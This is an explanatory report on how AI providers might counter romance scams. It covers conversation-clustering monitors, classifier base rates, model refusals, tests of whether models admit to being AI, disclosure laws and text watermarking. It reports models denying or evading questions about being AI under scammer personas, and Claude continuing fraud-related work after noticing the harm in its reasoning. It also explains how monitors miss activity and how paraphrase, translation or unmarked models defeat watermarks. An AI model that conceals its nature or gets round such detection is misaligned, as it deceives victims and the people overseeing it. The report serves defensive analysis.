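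The small models that a provider could most easily afford to run on every conversation can be poor at detecting scams. *Beyond Detection* (2026) gave five models scam conversations turn by turn and recorded when they stepped in. Qwen2.5-7B never stepped in on any of the 240 scams. Llama 3.1-8B stepped in on 58 of the 240 scams (24%) but also on 19 of 60 legitimate conversations (32%), so it flagged legitimate conversations at a higher rate than scams. Another of the five stepped in on half of the scams and wrongly flagged only one legitimate conversation. Because results differ so much between models, a provider would have to test its own detector.

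### Finding groups with Clio

Clio is a system Anthropic built to find patterns across very large numbers of conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model extracts features from each conversation, such as its topic, its language and the task the user wanted done.
2. Clio converts one of these descriptions into a list of numbers, arranged so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts the conversations into groups, or clusters.
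3. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and a summary, leaving out private details.
4. Clio arranges thousands of small clusters under broader headings that an analyst can browse.

For general research, Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes summaries that contain private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside analysis, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too small a cluster. Such a limit could hide a team of a dozen scammers. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it drops the minimum sizes and the privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts.

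Safety searches using Clio have found coordinated abuse that was hard to recognise in single conversations. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were working together. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play, which is closer to how a romance operation would run one persona across many accounts. Clio also found accounts that resold access to Claude. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it can connect requests that are worded differently, which would help detect scam workers who use one playbook in several languages.

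Using Clio, Tamkin and colleagues also found that the ordinary classifiers often missed sexually explicit text when the user had asked only for a translation. They didn't examine fraud, but a similar weakness there would be serious because scam workers use models most often for translation. The classifiers also wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV, perhaps because a CV contains so much personal information.

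A test run of Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so cost is not the main obstacle. In another test, with nearly 20,000 invented chats, Clio reconstructed the broad categories with 94% accuracy. Sorting a chat under "translation" is much easier than working out why someone wants the translation. A cluster of affectionate messages translated between Chinese and English could contain thousands of real couples and a few dozen scam workers. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't establish a user's intentions and isn't useful for finding rare behaviour. They therefore treat a cluster as a lead to investigate, and Anthropic did not automatically ban accounts because of one.

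Anthropic has added to Clio since then. Its August 2025 description of its safeguards lists Clio alongside hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to judge the user's account. This method can find problems that nobody specified beforehand. When Anthropic used it to monitor a version of Claude that could operate a computer, it found attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, even though the summariser's instructions hadn't mentioned explosives. Anthropic has also combined Clio, these summaries and ordinary classifiers in investigations that ended in bans.

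Researchers outside the company are developing related methods, so far mainly against other kinds of misuse. *Magnet* (2026) describes a detector that keeps a checklist of what a user has obtained from a model across separate sessions. For romance fraud, the list might include a persona, a set of wrong-number texts, a picture of a trading account and a letter demanding a tax payment. Each item has an innocent explanation, but few honest users would need all four.

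Clio analyses conversations in batches, so a scam could continue until the next run. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that groups suspicious activity across accounts as it happens. In simulations, it caught hacking about 30% earlier than a standard monitor, though the advantage shrank as innocent traffic increased.

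### One hundred scammers among a million accounts

Innocent traffic is a problem for every detector. Suppose, for example, that a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 100 of them belong to romance scammers. A classifier that catches 90% of the scammers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90 scammers and 9,999 innocent accounts.

Suppose the provider also checks for a second, independent signal, such as a login connection shared with accounts it has banned. Half of the flagged scammers show this signal, but only 0.5% of the flagged innocent accounts do.

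| Accounts remaining | Scammers | Innocent accounts | Share who are scammers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the classifier | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second signal | 45 | About 50 | 47% |

Even with the classifier's 90% catch rate and 1% false positive rate, banning everyone it flagged would ban 111 innocent users for every scammer. Using both signals would still ban slightly more innocent people than scammers. Neither result would justify an automatic ban.

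For human review, the second signal makes a much bigger difference. At ten minutes per account, checking everyone the classifier flagged would take almost 1,700 hours, while checking only the 95 or so who also show the second signal would take about 16. But the provider would then miss 55 of the 100 scammers. It could catch some of them by reviewing accounts with the second signal first and then moving on to the other flagged accounts. Those accounts include 45 scammers among nearly 10,000 innocent users, so a reviewer would have to check more than 200 accounts to find each one.

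The calculation also depends on the two signals being independent. Suppose the classifier reacts to affectionate messages in translation, and the second signal is regular use of both Chinese and English. Couples who live in different countries would then tend to trigger both. If the second signal kept 10% of the flagged innocent accounts instead of 0.5%, about 1,000 innocent accounts would remain alongside the 45 scammers. Login and payment records are useful partly because they have little to do with how romantic a message sounds.

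A much better classifier could work without the second signal, but it would be hard to prove that it was good enough. For half of its flags to be correct in this example, it could wrongly flag at most about one innocent account in 11,000. Adnan and colleagues' 150 innocent conversations are far too few to show that, because a detector that made no mistakes on them could still wrongly flag about 2% of innocent conversations in general. To be reasonably sure of a rate of one in 11,000, researchers would need to test the detector on more than 33,000 innocent conversations, including many between real couples, without a single false alarm.

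Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts for all kinds of violations in the second half of 2024, or about 6,000 a day, according to its *Platform Security*. Reviewing each account for ten minutes would have required around 125 people working eight hours every day, so software probably made many of the decisions. Users filed 36,000 appeals and won 1,500 of them. These figures don't show how many of the accounts were involved in fraud. They also don't reveal the false positive rate, because most banned users never appealed.

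The number of romance scammers on any provider's service is unknown. If there were 1,000 in the million accounts instead of 100, the same two signals would leave 450 scammers and about 50 innocent accounts, so nine out of ten remaining flags would be correct. A provider can get a similar improvement by starting with accounts that are already under suspicion. Suppose a messaging company passes on 100 accounts, half of which belong to scammers. The classifier whose flags were wrong 99% of the time across the whole service would flag 45 of the scammers and, on average, less than one innocent person.

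## Can models refuse the work or admit to being machines?

Usage monitoring usually finds a scammer only after a model has written or translated some of the messages. A provider can also train the model itself to refuse work that serves a fraud, and to admit to being a machine when someone asks. The model has to work out what a message is for before it can refuse. Admitting to being a machine requires no information about the scam, but the admission has to reach the target.

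### How a model learns to decline

A model trained only to predict text will continue a scammer's letter as readily as a recipe. Providers change this with further training. They pair requests with good replies, such as a refusal to forge a tax demand or a helpful explanation of a real one, and train the model until it tends to reply in the same way. In a later round, the model writes several replies to one request, people or another model rate them against written rules, and training makes replies like the higher-rated ones more likely.

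According to *SpecEval* (2025), Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution" of principles, while OpenAI's "model specification" covers both firm safety limits and matters of style, such as expressing empathy.

This training gives the model a tendency to refuse requests that resemble the frauds in its training examples, rather than a list of forbidden acts to look up. The model will probably decline to write a letter telling Martin to pay 30% tax on invented profits. It is less likely to refuse a request to "translate this warmly", which resembles many honest translation requests. Providers also train models not to refuse harmless requests, because a chatbot that refused to write any love letter would be of little use.

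Translation and warmth are both dual-use, meaning that they serve honest and dishonest purposes. Gressel and colleagues point out that scammers exploit the empathy and memory that honest users want from a model.

### One message, three senders

Suppose three people paste the same Chinese message into a chatbot and ask for warm, natural English. In the message, a woman asks a man whether his knee let him sleep and says she wishes she could make him breakfast. The first person is the worker who plays Elena, the second is Lin, a nurse in Chengdu whose boyfriend in Ohio speaks no Chinese, and the third is a novelist who wants the line for a character.

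| Sender | Where the English text goes | What the model would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Scam worker | To Martin, as a message from Elena | Elena doesn't exist, and a colleague will later take Martin's money |
| Lin | To her boyfriend | Lin is who she says she is and isn't after his savings |
| Novelist | Into a manuscript | Nobody will receive the message as real |

None of these facts is in the request. All three people use identical words, so a model that judges only the request has to treat them alike. If it refused 90% of scam workers' requests of this kind, it would also refuse 90% of those from couples like Lin and her boyfriend. A more intelligent model would have the same problem because it would still lack these facts.

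The model could ask what the message is for, but the worker would need only five seconds to say it is for a boyfriend, and the model can't check. Lin would truthfully give the same answer, and if she sent 50 messages a day, she would soon tire of being asked.

More text can help a model judge a request, but it can also mislead the model. If the novelist is writing about a scam compound, her next chapter may contain a demand for tax on a frozen trading account. Her request then looks the most criminal of the three, while the worker is still asking about breakfast. A worker who pastes in the whole chat, including the uncle who trades cryptocurrency, gives the model more evidence, but the worker chooses how much to paste.

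A model answering in one conversation normally can't see the worker's similar conversations with 20 other men, so providers need usage monitoring to find them.

### How strict should refusal be?

Unlike an investigation, a refusal takes effect before Martin reads anything. It doesn't require the provider to store the conversation or let an employee read it, so it can also work for customers with zero data retention.

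Refusing a request rarely harms honest users when the request has few honest uses, as with Date Bait's letter about an invented data error or the fake lawyers' bar association card. Refusing these requests would also hinder the fraud at the point when the victim hands over money.

Providers would also do well to be strict about developers' system prompts, since an honest companion app has little reason to tell a model to hide from customers that it is software. Exceptions include the trust experiment by Gressel and colleagues, which needed such an instruction and had an ethics board's approval. Providers could approve such studies case by case. A model could also stop when it recognises the harm itself. Claude did not do so in some of GTG-15001's chats, even though it had identified the problem in its reasoning, and stopping there would not have blocked any of Lin's translations.

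The strongest argument against strict models is that they would interfere with ordinary affection. Lin and her boyfriend have no common language, and a model that treated affectionate messages as possible fraud would leave them with a cruder translator or none. People who knowingly use a companion app would find such a model cold, and novelists would lose help with both love scenes and crime scenes. Most of the harm would fall on people dating across a language barrier, because their requests look most like those of scam workers.

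Scammers can get around refusals by dividing the work into pieces that each look harmless, such as a biography for a furniture importer, a remark about breakfast and a plain explanation of how cryptocurrency trading works. If a model still refuses a translation, the worker can use an ordinary translation program, and KT's software for scam workers already includes three. Someone who runs an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing.

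Refusals can also make an operation harder to investigate. Scammers learn from each one which wording to avoid, and if they move to another service, the provider has less evidence about the rest of the network. A provider therefore gains most by refusing requests to forge documents, invent fees or deceive people about who is writing. Refusing to write romantic messages would mainly hurt real couples, since scammers have many other ways to get them.

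### Asking Elena whether she is a machine

AI disclosure doesn't require guessing a sender's motives. If software ran Elena's side of the chat and Martin asked whether she was a bot, it could answer truthfully without any information about the uncle, the trading site or the other 20 men.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether models would admit to being machines. They gave the persona instruction from their trust experiment to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. They then asked each model five plain questions, 20 times each and always in a new session. The simplest was "Are you a bot?" In another, they told the model that deceiving people with AI was unethical and asked it to admit what it was. The models did not disclose that they were AI in any of the 300 answers.

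A model that made no disclosures in 100 answers probably has a true disclosure rate below about 3% for these questions under this instruction. The result is weak evidence about other questions or instructions, because the researchers used only five wordings and one persona prompt, which they had designed to keep the model in character. It was still a fair test of what a determined scammer could achieve, since a scammer would also write instructions to keep the model in character.

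The same thing happened with a real person in the week-long experiment. One participant found the replies suspiciously kind and caring and asked the partner whether he was using AI to answer. The model claimed to be typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. The participant wrote "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real" after the researchers revealed that the partner was a model.

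All three models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. In August 2025, Gressel and colleagues told Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that models would deny being machines when a system prompt instructed them to. Tests of later models show how much has changed since then.

### Later models do better until someone tells them not to

The largest such test is *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its researchers showed 784 people from 49 countries short scenes, including chats on dating sites, and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was a machine. The researchers then gave 17 text models roles in such scenes, using system prompts that didn't mention disclosure, and asked the models the questions they had collected, in five languages.

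When people asked directly, the models disclosed that they were machines at rates from 8% to 92%. GPT-4o did so for 13% of the questions and the newer GPT-5.1 for 86%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, reached 92%, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 reached 66%. All the Google models were near the bottom. The gaps between models from the same company suggest that disclosure depends heavily on training choices, so a provider could probably increase it.

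The researchers also tested how often the three best text models and the three best speech models would still disclose that they were machines when instructed to hide it. These six models disclosed it in 75% to 91% of cases without a role and in 52% to 78% with one. Adding a single sentence that told them to conceal their nature lowered the rates to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% without a role to less than 5% with the added sentence.

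The figures with the added sentence are the relevant ones for romance fraud, because a scammer who automates Elena will certainly add it. The 2026 results are better than the 0% that Gressel and colleagues found, but the difference matters little to Martin if the model admits to being a machine in at most one of every four attempts. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

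Conversation length had no consistent effect on disclosure. After 20 turns, the same model might admit to being a machine much more often in one scene and much less often in another. Twenty turns is only a morning's chat for Martin and Elena, so the test can't show how a model would answer after three months.

An earlier paper, *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), found that hostile instructions make models less likely to admit being machines. The tests used 20 questions and 35 system prompts. The models included open-weight ones from Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which a scammer could run privately.

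Giving a model a human role can be enough to stop it from disclosing that it is an AI, even without an order to hide it. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested 16 open-weight models with questions about the source of their knowledge and expertise. With neutral instructions, the models mentioned being an AI in more than 99% of answers, but when they played a professional the average fell to 36%. As a financial adviser, the role closest to Elena's when she explains her uncle's trading, they disclosed it in 35% of answers to the opening question. The questions did not ask outright whether the speaker was a machine, so leaving it out was less deceptive than denying it would have been. Adding permission to answer honestly about its nature raised the rate from 23% to 67%, while a general instruction to be honest barely helped. A provider could train a model to act as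 if it had this permission, though a scammer's instructions to the contrary would still work against that training.

### Most people don't ask

Disclosure on request also works only if the target asks. Only 31% of the responses *RealityTest* collected contained a direct question about whether the other party was a machine or a human, although the researchers had told everyone to find out. The share was lower in dating scenes, probably because people didn't want to insult a real match. They more often asked the other party to do something, such as join a video call.

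Suppose 31 of 100 targets asked directly whether they were talking to a machine, and the model told the truth 27% of the time, the highest rate under instructions to hide that it was one. About eight of the 100 would find out. In a real romance scam the number would probably be smaller, because nobody would have told the targets to be suspicious. A notice at the start of the chat would reach all 100, but a scam operation that controls the software has no reason to show one.

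### What providers promise

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The Model Spec sets out a "chain of command", in which OpenAI's platform rules outrank the developer's instructions, which in turn outrank the user's. OpenAI explains that users and developers can override most of the guidelines, within limits set by the platform rules. A shop can therefore give its assistant a name and a cheerful manner.

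In an automated romance scam, the scammer is the developer and Martin is the user. Under OpenAI's chain of command, Elena's system prompt outranks Martin's question on matters OpenAI leaves to developers. This helps explain why models maintain a false persona so obediently, since the same obedience makes them useful to honest businesses.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets developers give Claude another name and personality but says Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. Because the rule covers only sincere questions, Claude can stay in character when a user has asked it to play a human in a story. Anthropic's usage policies separately require its customers to tell consumers when they are talking to an AI, but GTG-15001's dating apps advertised that users would be talking to humans.

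Claude Opus 4.6, released after the constitution, admitted to being a machine less than 5% of the time in *RealityTest* when ordered to hide it. This result can't show how often Claude broke Anthropic's rule, because the constitution forbids denial, while *RealityTest* measured open admission. The test counts a reply like "What a funny question!" as a failure to disclose, although it neither admits nor denies anything. The result does show that the rule is too narrow to protect Martin, because a playful evasion would reassure him as much as a lie would.

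### Whom the laws bind

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, which goes further than banning lies about it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the Act, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that it did not postpone this duty. A related duty to mark generated content started later for some systems.

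Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a system must notify people that it is AI no later than the first interaction, and a line in the terms and conditions is not enough. Where people may form an emotional attachment, as with AI companions, the system will probably need to repeat the notice. It must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or the conversation suggests they are confused about it. The guidelines don't bind courts, but national authorities will probably use them.

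"Provider" here means anyone who develops an AI system and offers it under their own name or builds one for their own use, not just a company that runs a language model. A studio that built dating apps on Claude and offered them in the EU would be the provider of those apps, wherever it was based. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* notes that the duties apply to AI systems, not to the underlying models. Anthropic or OpenAI therefore has to meet the requirement for its own chatbot, but not for every program that a customer connects to its API. The Commission only encourages companies that supply models to build in disclosure as well.

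California has two relevant laws. The older one, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. It applies to the person who uses the bot and exempts anyone who discloses the bot. Elena's investment pitch might count as promoting a service, but the three months of affection before any pitch fit the wording less well. A bill to amend the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

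The newer law covers companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to sustain a relationship over many conversations. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* applies to the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. If a reasonable person would believe they were talking to a human, the operator must clearly tell them that they are not. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) lists the exclusions, including chatbots that businesses use only for customer service. Injured users can sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

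In September 2026, California added to these duties with a law that sets time limits for minors and requires safety plans (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law is mainly meant to protect children, so it offers little to Martin, who is 58.

The table applies the three disclosure rules to Martin, supposing that he lives where each one is in force.

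| Rule | Who has to comply | If software chats with Martin | If a worker pastes in a model's drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Whoever provides the AI system that interacts with people | Applies to the operation that built the system | Doesn't apply |
| California's bot law | The person who uses the bot | Probably applies once the investment pitch begins | Doesn't apply, because a person runs the account |
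| California's companion-chatbot law | The operator of the companion chatbot platform | Applies to a dating app with machine personas, less clearly to a program that texts him | Probably doesn't apply |

These laws won't make a scam compound disclose anything, since its owners already commit fraud and often much worse crimes. They can have more effect on companies with something to lose. A firm that sells automatic reply software in Europe may have to build in disclosure, and a user in California can sue a dating app that passes machines off as people. Neither helps if the company uses a false name and has no known address.

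### When a person presses send

Every form of AI disclosure depends on the model talking directly to the person who needs to know it is a machine. In most of the documented cases, the model is talking to a scam worker, who already knows that ChatGPT is a machine. The victim doesn't see a notice on the worker's screen, because the worker copies only the model's text into the chat.

If Martin asks Elena whether she is a bot, the worker may paste the question into the model and ask for a translation, and the model's proper response is just to translate it well. If the worker also asks for a reply, the model might draft one in which Elena laughs and says she is real. Anthropic's rule about sincere questions hardly covers this, because the person using the model hasn't asked what it is. The reply also isn't false in the sense Martin meant, since a human will read and send it, although it still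 deceives him because Elena is invented.

The law makes the same distinction. The European Commission excludes cases where a person passes on a model's output, such as a customer service worker who uses an AI assistant, and it excludes automated translation tools altogether. California's bot law covers only accounts whose activity is all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person", as quoted in Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). These exclusions are reasonable, because without them Lin might have to attach a warning to every message she had translated for her boyfriend.

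Some operations fall between the two cases. GTG-15001 paid real people to tap one of three replies that a model had suggested. The Commission requires disclosure when a service mixes human and machine messages, unless people have "properly reviewed and sent" the machine's output. Someone who taps a suggestion every few seconds arguably hasn't reviewed it much, but no court has decided how much review is enough.

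Gressel and colleagues suggest that people test an online partner with tasks that humans do better than models, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. This could expose a chatbot that nobody is supervising, at least until models improve at the chosen task. The worker who plays Elena would still pass, because he can solve the puzzle himself and then go back to using ChatGPT for his messages.

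## Would watermarking expose machine-written messages?

A watermark is a pattern in the model's choice of words, so it stays in the text when a scam worker copies a message into the chat, whereas an AI notice on the worker's screen never reaches the victim. Watermarking could therefore expose the most common known use of language models in romance fraud, in which a person sends messages that a model has drafted or translated. But someone has to run a detector on the messages, and the detector needs a fair amount of text.

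### Counting green words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a simple watermarking scheme. Before the model writes each token, a program combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed share of all tokens, called g. The program then slightly raises the probability of green tokens, which the model then chooses more often where several words would do.

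Suppose Elena's message begins "I hope your knee feels". "Better" and "okay" would both fit, and if "okay" is green, the model becomes more likely to choose it. The lists change with every token, so "okay" may be red in the next sentence, and Martin can't spot the watermark by looking for a word that appears unusually often.

Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. People who write without the key also hit green tokens by luck, at a rate of about g. The detector measures how far the count exceeds that rate:

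z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

T is the number of tokens in the text and G is the number of green ones. Unmarked text would contain about gT green tokens by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that with a threshold of 4, the detector would wrongly flag unmarked text about 3 times in 100,000.

The table below assumes that half of all tokens are green (g = 0.5) and that the model picks a green one 70% of the time.

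| Text | Tokens (T) | Green tokens (G) | Expected by luck | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chat message | 25 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Four messages | 100 | 70 | 50 | 5 | 4 |
| Sixteen messages | 400 | 280 | 200 | 10 | 8 |

A typical text from Elena is about 19 words, or 25 tokens. To pass the threshold, at least 23 of those tokens would have to be green, which happens in fewer than 1 in 100 marked messages of that length. At 100 tokens, about half of the marked texts would pass, and at 400 almost all of them would. A detector would therefore miss nearly all of Elena's messages if it checked them one at a time, but pooling a day of them could make detection almost certain.

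Couples repeat themselves, which complicates pooling. If Elena asks "Did you sleep well?" on 90 mornings, the same tokens follow each other and get the same colours every time. A detector that counted all 90 would treat a chance match with the watermark as overwhelming evidence, even if a person had typed the phrase. It should count a repeated phrase only once, which leaves less usable text than the length of the chat suggests.

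Watermarking also requires that the model have a choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word can follow "Principia", so the watermark can't influence the choice. Small talk usually gives the model more words to choose from.

### What editing and translation do to the count

Scam workers often mix a model's sentences with their own or with lines from a playbook. Those unmarked words are green only half the time in this example, so they make the watermark harder to detect.

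| What Elena's side of the chat contains | Green tokens | z for 400 tokens | Tokens needed for an average z of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model's words | 70% | 8 | 100 |
| Half the model's words, half the worker's | 60% | 4 | 400 |
| A quarter the model's words | 55% | 2 | 1,600 |
| A translation by a tool that adds no mark | 50% | 0 | No amount is enough |

Halving the share of watermarked text quadruples the amount of text the detector needs. Martin's own replies would also lower that share, so the detector should leave them out.

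Scattered edits weaken a watermark disproportionately because each token's colour depends on what precedes it. In the green-list scheme, replacing one token can spoil the evidence from that token and the next. In schemes that use the four preceding tokens, one replacement can spoil the evidence from five. If someone replaces a random 10% of the tokens in such a text, only about 59% of the tokens are unchanged and still follow their original four tokens. At 25%, only about 24% are. The z of 8 for 400 tokens would fall to 4.7 with 10% replaced and to 1.9 with 25% replaced.

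OpenAI measured a similarly steep decline with its new watermark, textGrain. According to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, the detector found 92% of unaltered 400-token watermarked texts, 66% after OpenAI replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and 17% after it replaced 25%.

Translation can remove a watermark or add one. If a worker drafts a reply in Chinese with a watermarked model and then uses an ordinary translation program, the watermark disappears because the program produces all the English wording. A watermarked model can add its mark when it generates the English translation itself, and Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations carry its watermark. Scam workers use models most often for translation, so many of their messages could be detectable even when a person wrote the Chinese original.

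Researchers are trying to make watermarks that better survive paraphrasing and translation. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that paraphrasing marked text with one model, or translating it into Chinese and back with another, weakened detection, though longer texts recovered some of the signal. In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) tie the watermark's pattern to the meaning of words, so that part of the pattern remains after paraphrase or translation. They report particularly good results against translation.

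Watermarks are still hard to detect in short texts. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) studied short passages paraphrased up to eight times, but the shortest had 300 tokens, about as many as 12 of Elena's messages. *Look It Up* (2026) presents a watermark for reviews and social media posts, which are closer to chat messages. It tested edits to at most 10% of the tokens and excluded heavy paraphrasing, on the grounds that anyone able to do that could often generate unmarked text instead.

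### What the EU requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

A code of practice explains how providers can comply. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), but the underlying duty is mandatory. Anthropic says around 190 organisations have signed the code. Information Age names OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among those that have agreed to the rules.

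According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, the code covers only text passages longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The limit is sensible for a single passage, since a detector would rarely recognise a shorter one, but it suits romance fraud badly. If software asks a model for each of Elena's replies separately, every reply is below the limit. A provider that followed the code exactly could then leave the whole courtship unmarked, and pooling the messages would not reveal a watermark.

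The Act also requires visible labels on deepfakes and on some published text about matters of public interest. A private message about Martin's knee is neither, so he would see no label.

### Which models leave a mark today?

Google DeepMind developed SynthID-Text, the method now in widest use, and published it in *Nature* in 2024. It selects each token through a knockout tournament instead of using a green list. The model draws several candidates for the next token from its usual probabilities, and the key gives them random-looking scores. The higher score wins each round, and the final winner goes into the text. A detector with the key can later check whether the chosen tokens score higher than expected by chance.

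Google uses a watermarking method called SynthID-Text in its chatbot, Gemini, and has released the code for others, as InfoQ (2026) reports. The method selects each word through a tournament between candidates. Words with a higher probability under the model enter the tournament more often, so the method mostly affects the choice between words the model might have used anyway. Google DeepMind tested it on part of Gemini's traffic and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

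Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would use a version of the same method. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to one region. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark now covers models ranging from the small Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, and applies to short replies as well as long ones. On six older models, certain developer settings can make the mark unreliable. GTG-15001's dating apps sent their 2.36 million messages in April, before the watermarking began, so checking those conversations now would find no watermark.

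OpenAI took longer to decide. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed an early text watermark in 2022. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had had a working tool for about a year. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes a person as saying, "It's just a matter of pressing a button." An OpenAI survey had found that people worldwide supported the idea of a detection tool by four to one, according to Willison (2024).

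OpenAI gave two main reasons for holding back its text watermarking tool. The Decoder (2024) reports that the tool worked well after small changes to the text but was less reliable when someone translated the text or had another model rewrite it, which made the watermark "trivial" to bypass. OpenAI also worried about the effect on people who use ChatGPT to improve their writing in a second language.

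OpenAI changed course on 5 October 2026 with textGrain, a text watermark. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents textGrain as a response to the AI Act and still calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI plans to watermark eligible ChatGPT text by default only in the EU. API customers anywhere can choose to turn the watermark on for certain models.

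This leaves a large gap in detecting romance fraud, because the insiders who described their use of AI all relied on ChatGPT. A worker in Cambodia would normally get unmarked text from ChatGPT, even when writing to a target in Germany. Using a VPN to appear to be in the EU might change that, but OpenAI hasn't published its criteria for eligible text. A scam operation with an API account has no reason to turn on watermarking.

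In OpenAI's own tests on unedited text about psychology topics, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. OpenAI aimed for a false positive rate of 1%, which is much looser than the green-list threshold of 4. A dating site that checked a million unmarked conversations would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them at 1%, compared with about 30 at the stricter threshold. If OpenAI's threshold were equally strict, its detector would miss more of the marked passages.

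Each provider has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from ChatGPT or Gemini. A scammer therefore needs only one adequate model without a watermark, and software such as CloudSeven offers many to choose from.

Watermarking is hardest to enforce on open-weight models, because whoever runs one controls the program that picks each token and can leave out the watermarking step. Christ, Gunn and colleagues explain in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* that the usual methods work only if the provider keeps the model secret. They designed a scheme for open models, but it can't add a watermark to copies people have already downloaded.

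### Who would run the detector?

Martin would gain the most from a check, but he can't run one. Anthropic's text detector is open to organisations such as regulators, police forces, news media and researchers, and to a few businesses that have to check their own Claude output. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations. In *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026), Aaronson said he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detectors.

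Outsiders can't easily detect a watermark without its key. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, used only prompts and replies to test whether Claude Fable 5.1 has a watermark, as Anthropic says it does. The test had Claude write a number and then choose one of four words, to see whether changing the number shifted the choice in the way a watermark would. A published version of the test found nothing in any of ten set-ups. A redesigned version found a clear shift, but Claude had refused 44% of the requests, and the refusals were uneven enough to make the planned verdict inconclusive. Martin would have a harder task, since he can't choose what the model behind Elena writes.

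Providers have a reason to restrict access to their watermark detectors, since a scam operation with unlimited access could test each draft and reword it until the watermark was no longer detected. Cryptographers have designed watermarks that anyone can check without a secret key, but scammers could run that check too.

Even with access, Martin would have to become suspicious and then copy Elena's messages into several companies' detectors. If none found a mark, he might conclude that Elena was real, which could help the scammer. The messages could still have come from an unmarked model, a translation program or a worker writing in their own English.

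A dating site is better placed to check for a watermark at the beginning, because it can read the messages on its own service and pool everything Elena writes. If she sends 20 messages of 25 tokens a day, the site has 500 tokens by the first evening, which is enough in the green-list example if a watermarked model wrote most of them. The site has to check quickly, because scammers soon suggest moving to another app. Anthropic doesn't list dating sites among the groups eligible for its detector, so they would probably need a new arrangement.

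Once the couple move to an encrypted messaging app, the company that runs it can't read their messages. It could put the detector on Martin's phone, but then the secret key would be on millions of phones, where someone could extract it and use it to remove or forge marks. If the phone instead sent the messages to the provider to check, the conversation would no longer be private.

Police are best placed to check messages for a watermark, though only after the victim has lost money. A victim can give them three months of messages, which is far more text than a detector needs. The watermark doesn't identify the user, but investigators would know from a match which provider to approach. That provider might then find the scammer's account by searching for the same sentences, if it still had them.

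### Lin's messages carry the mark too

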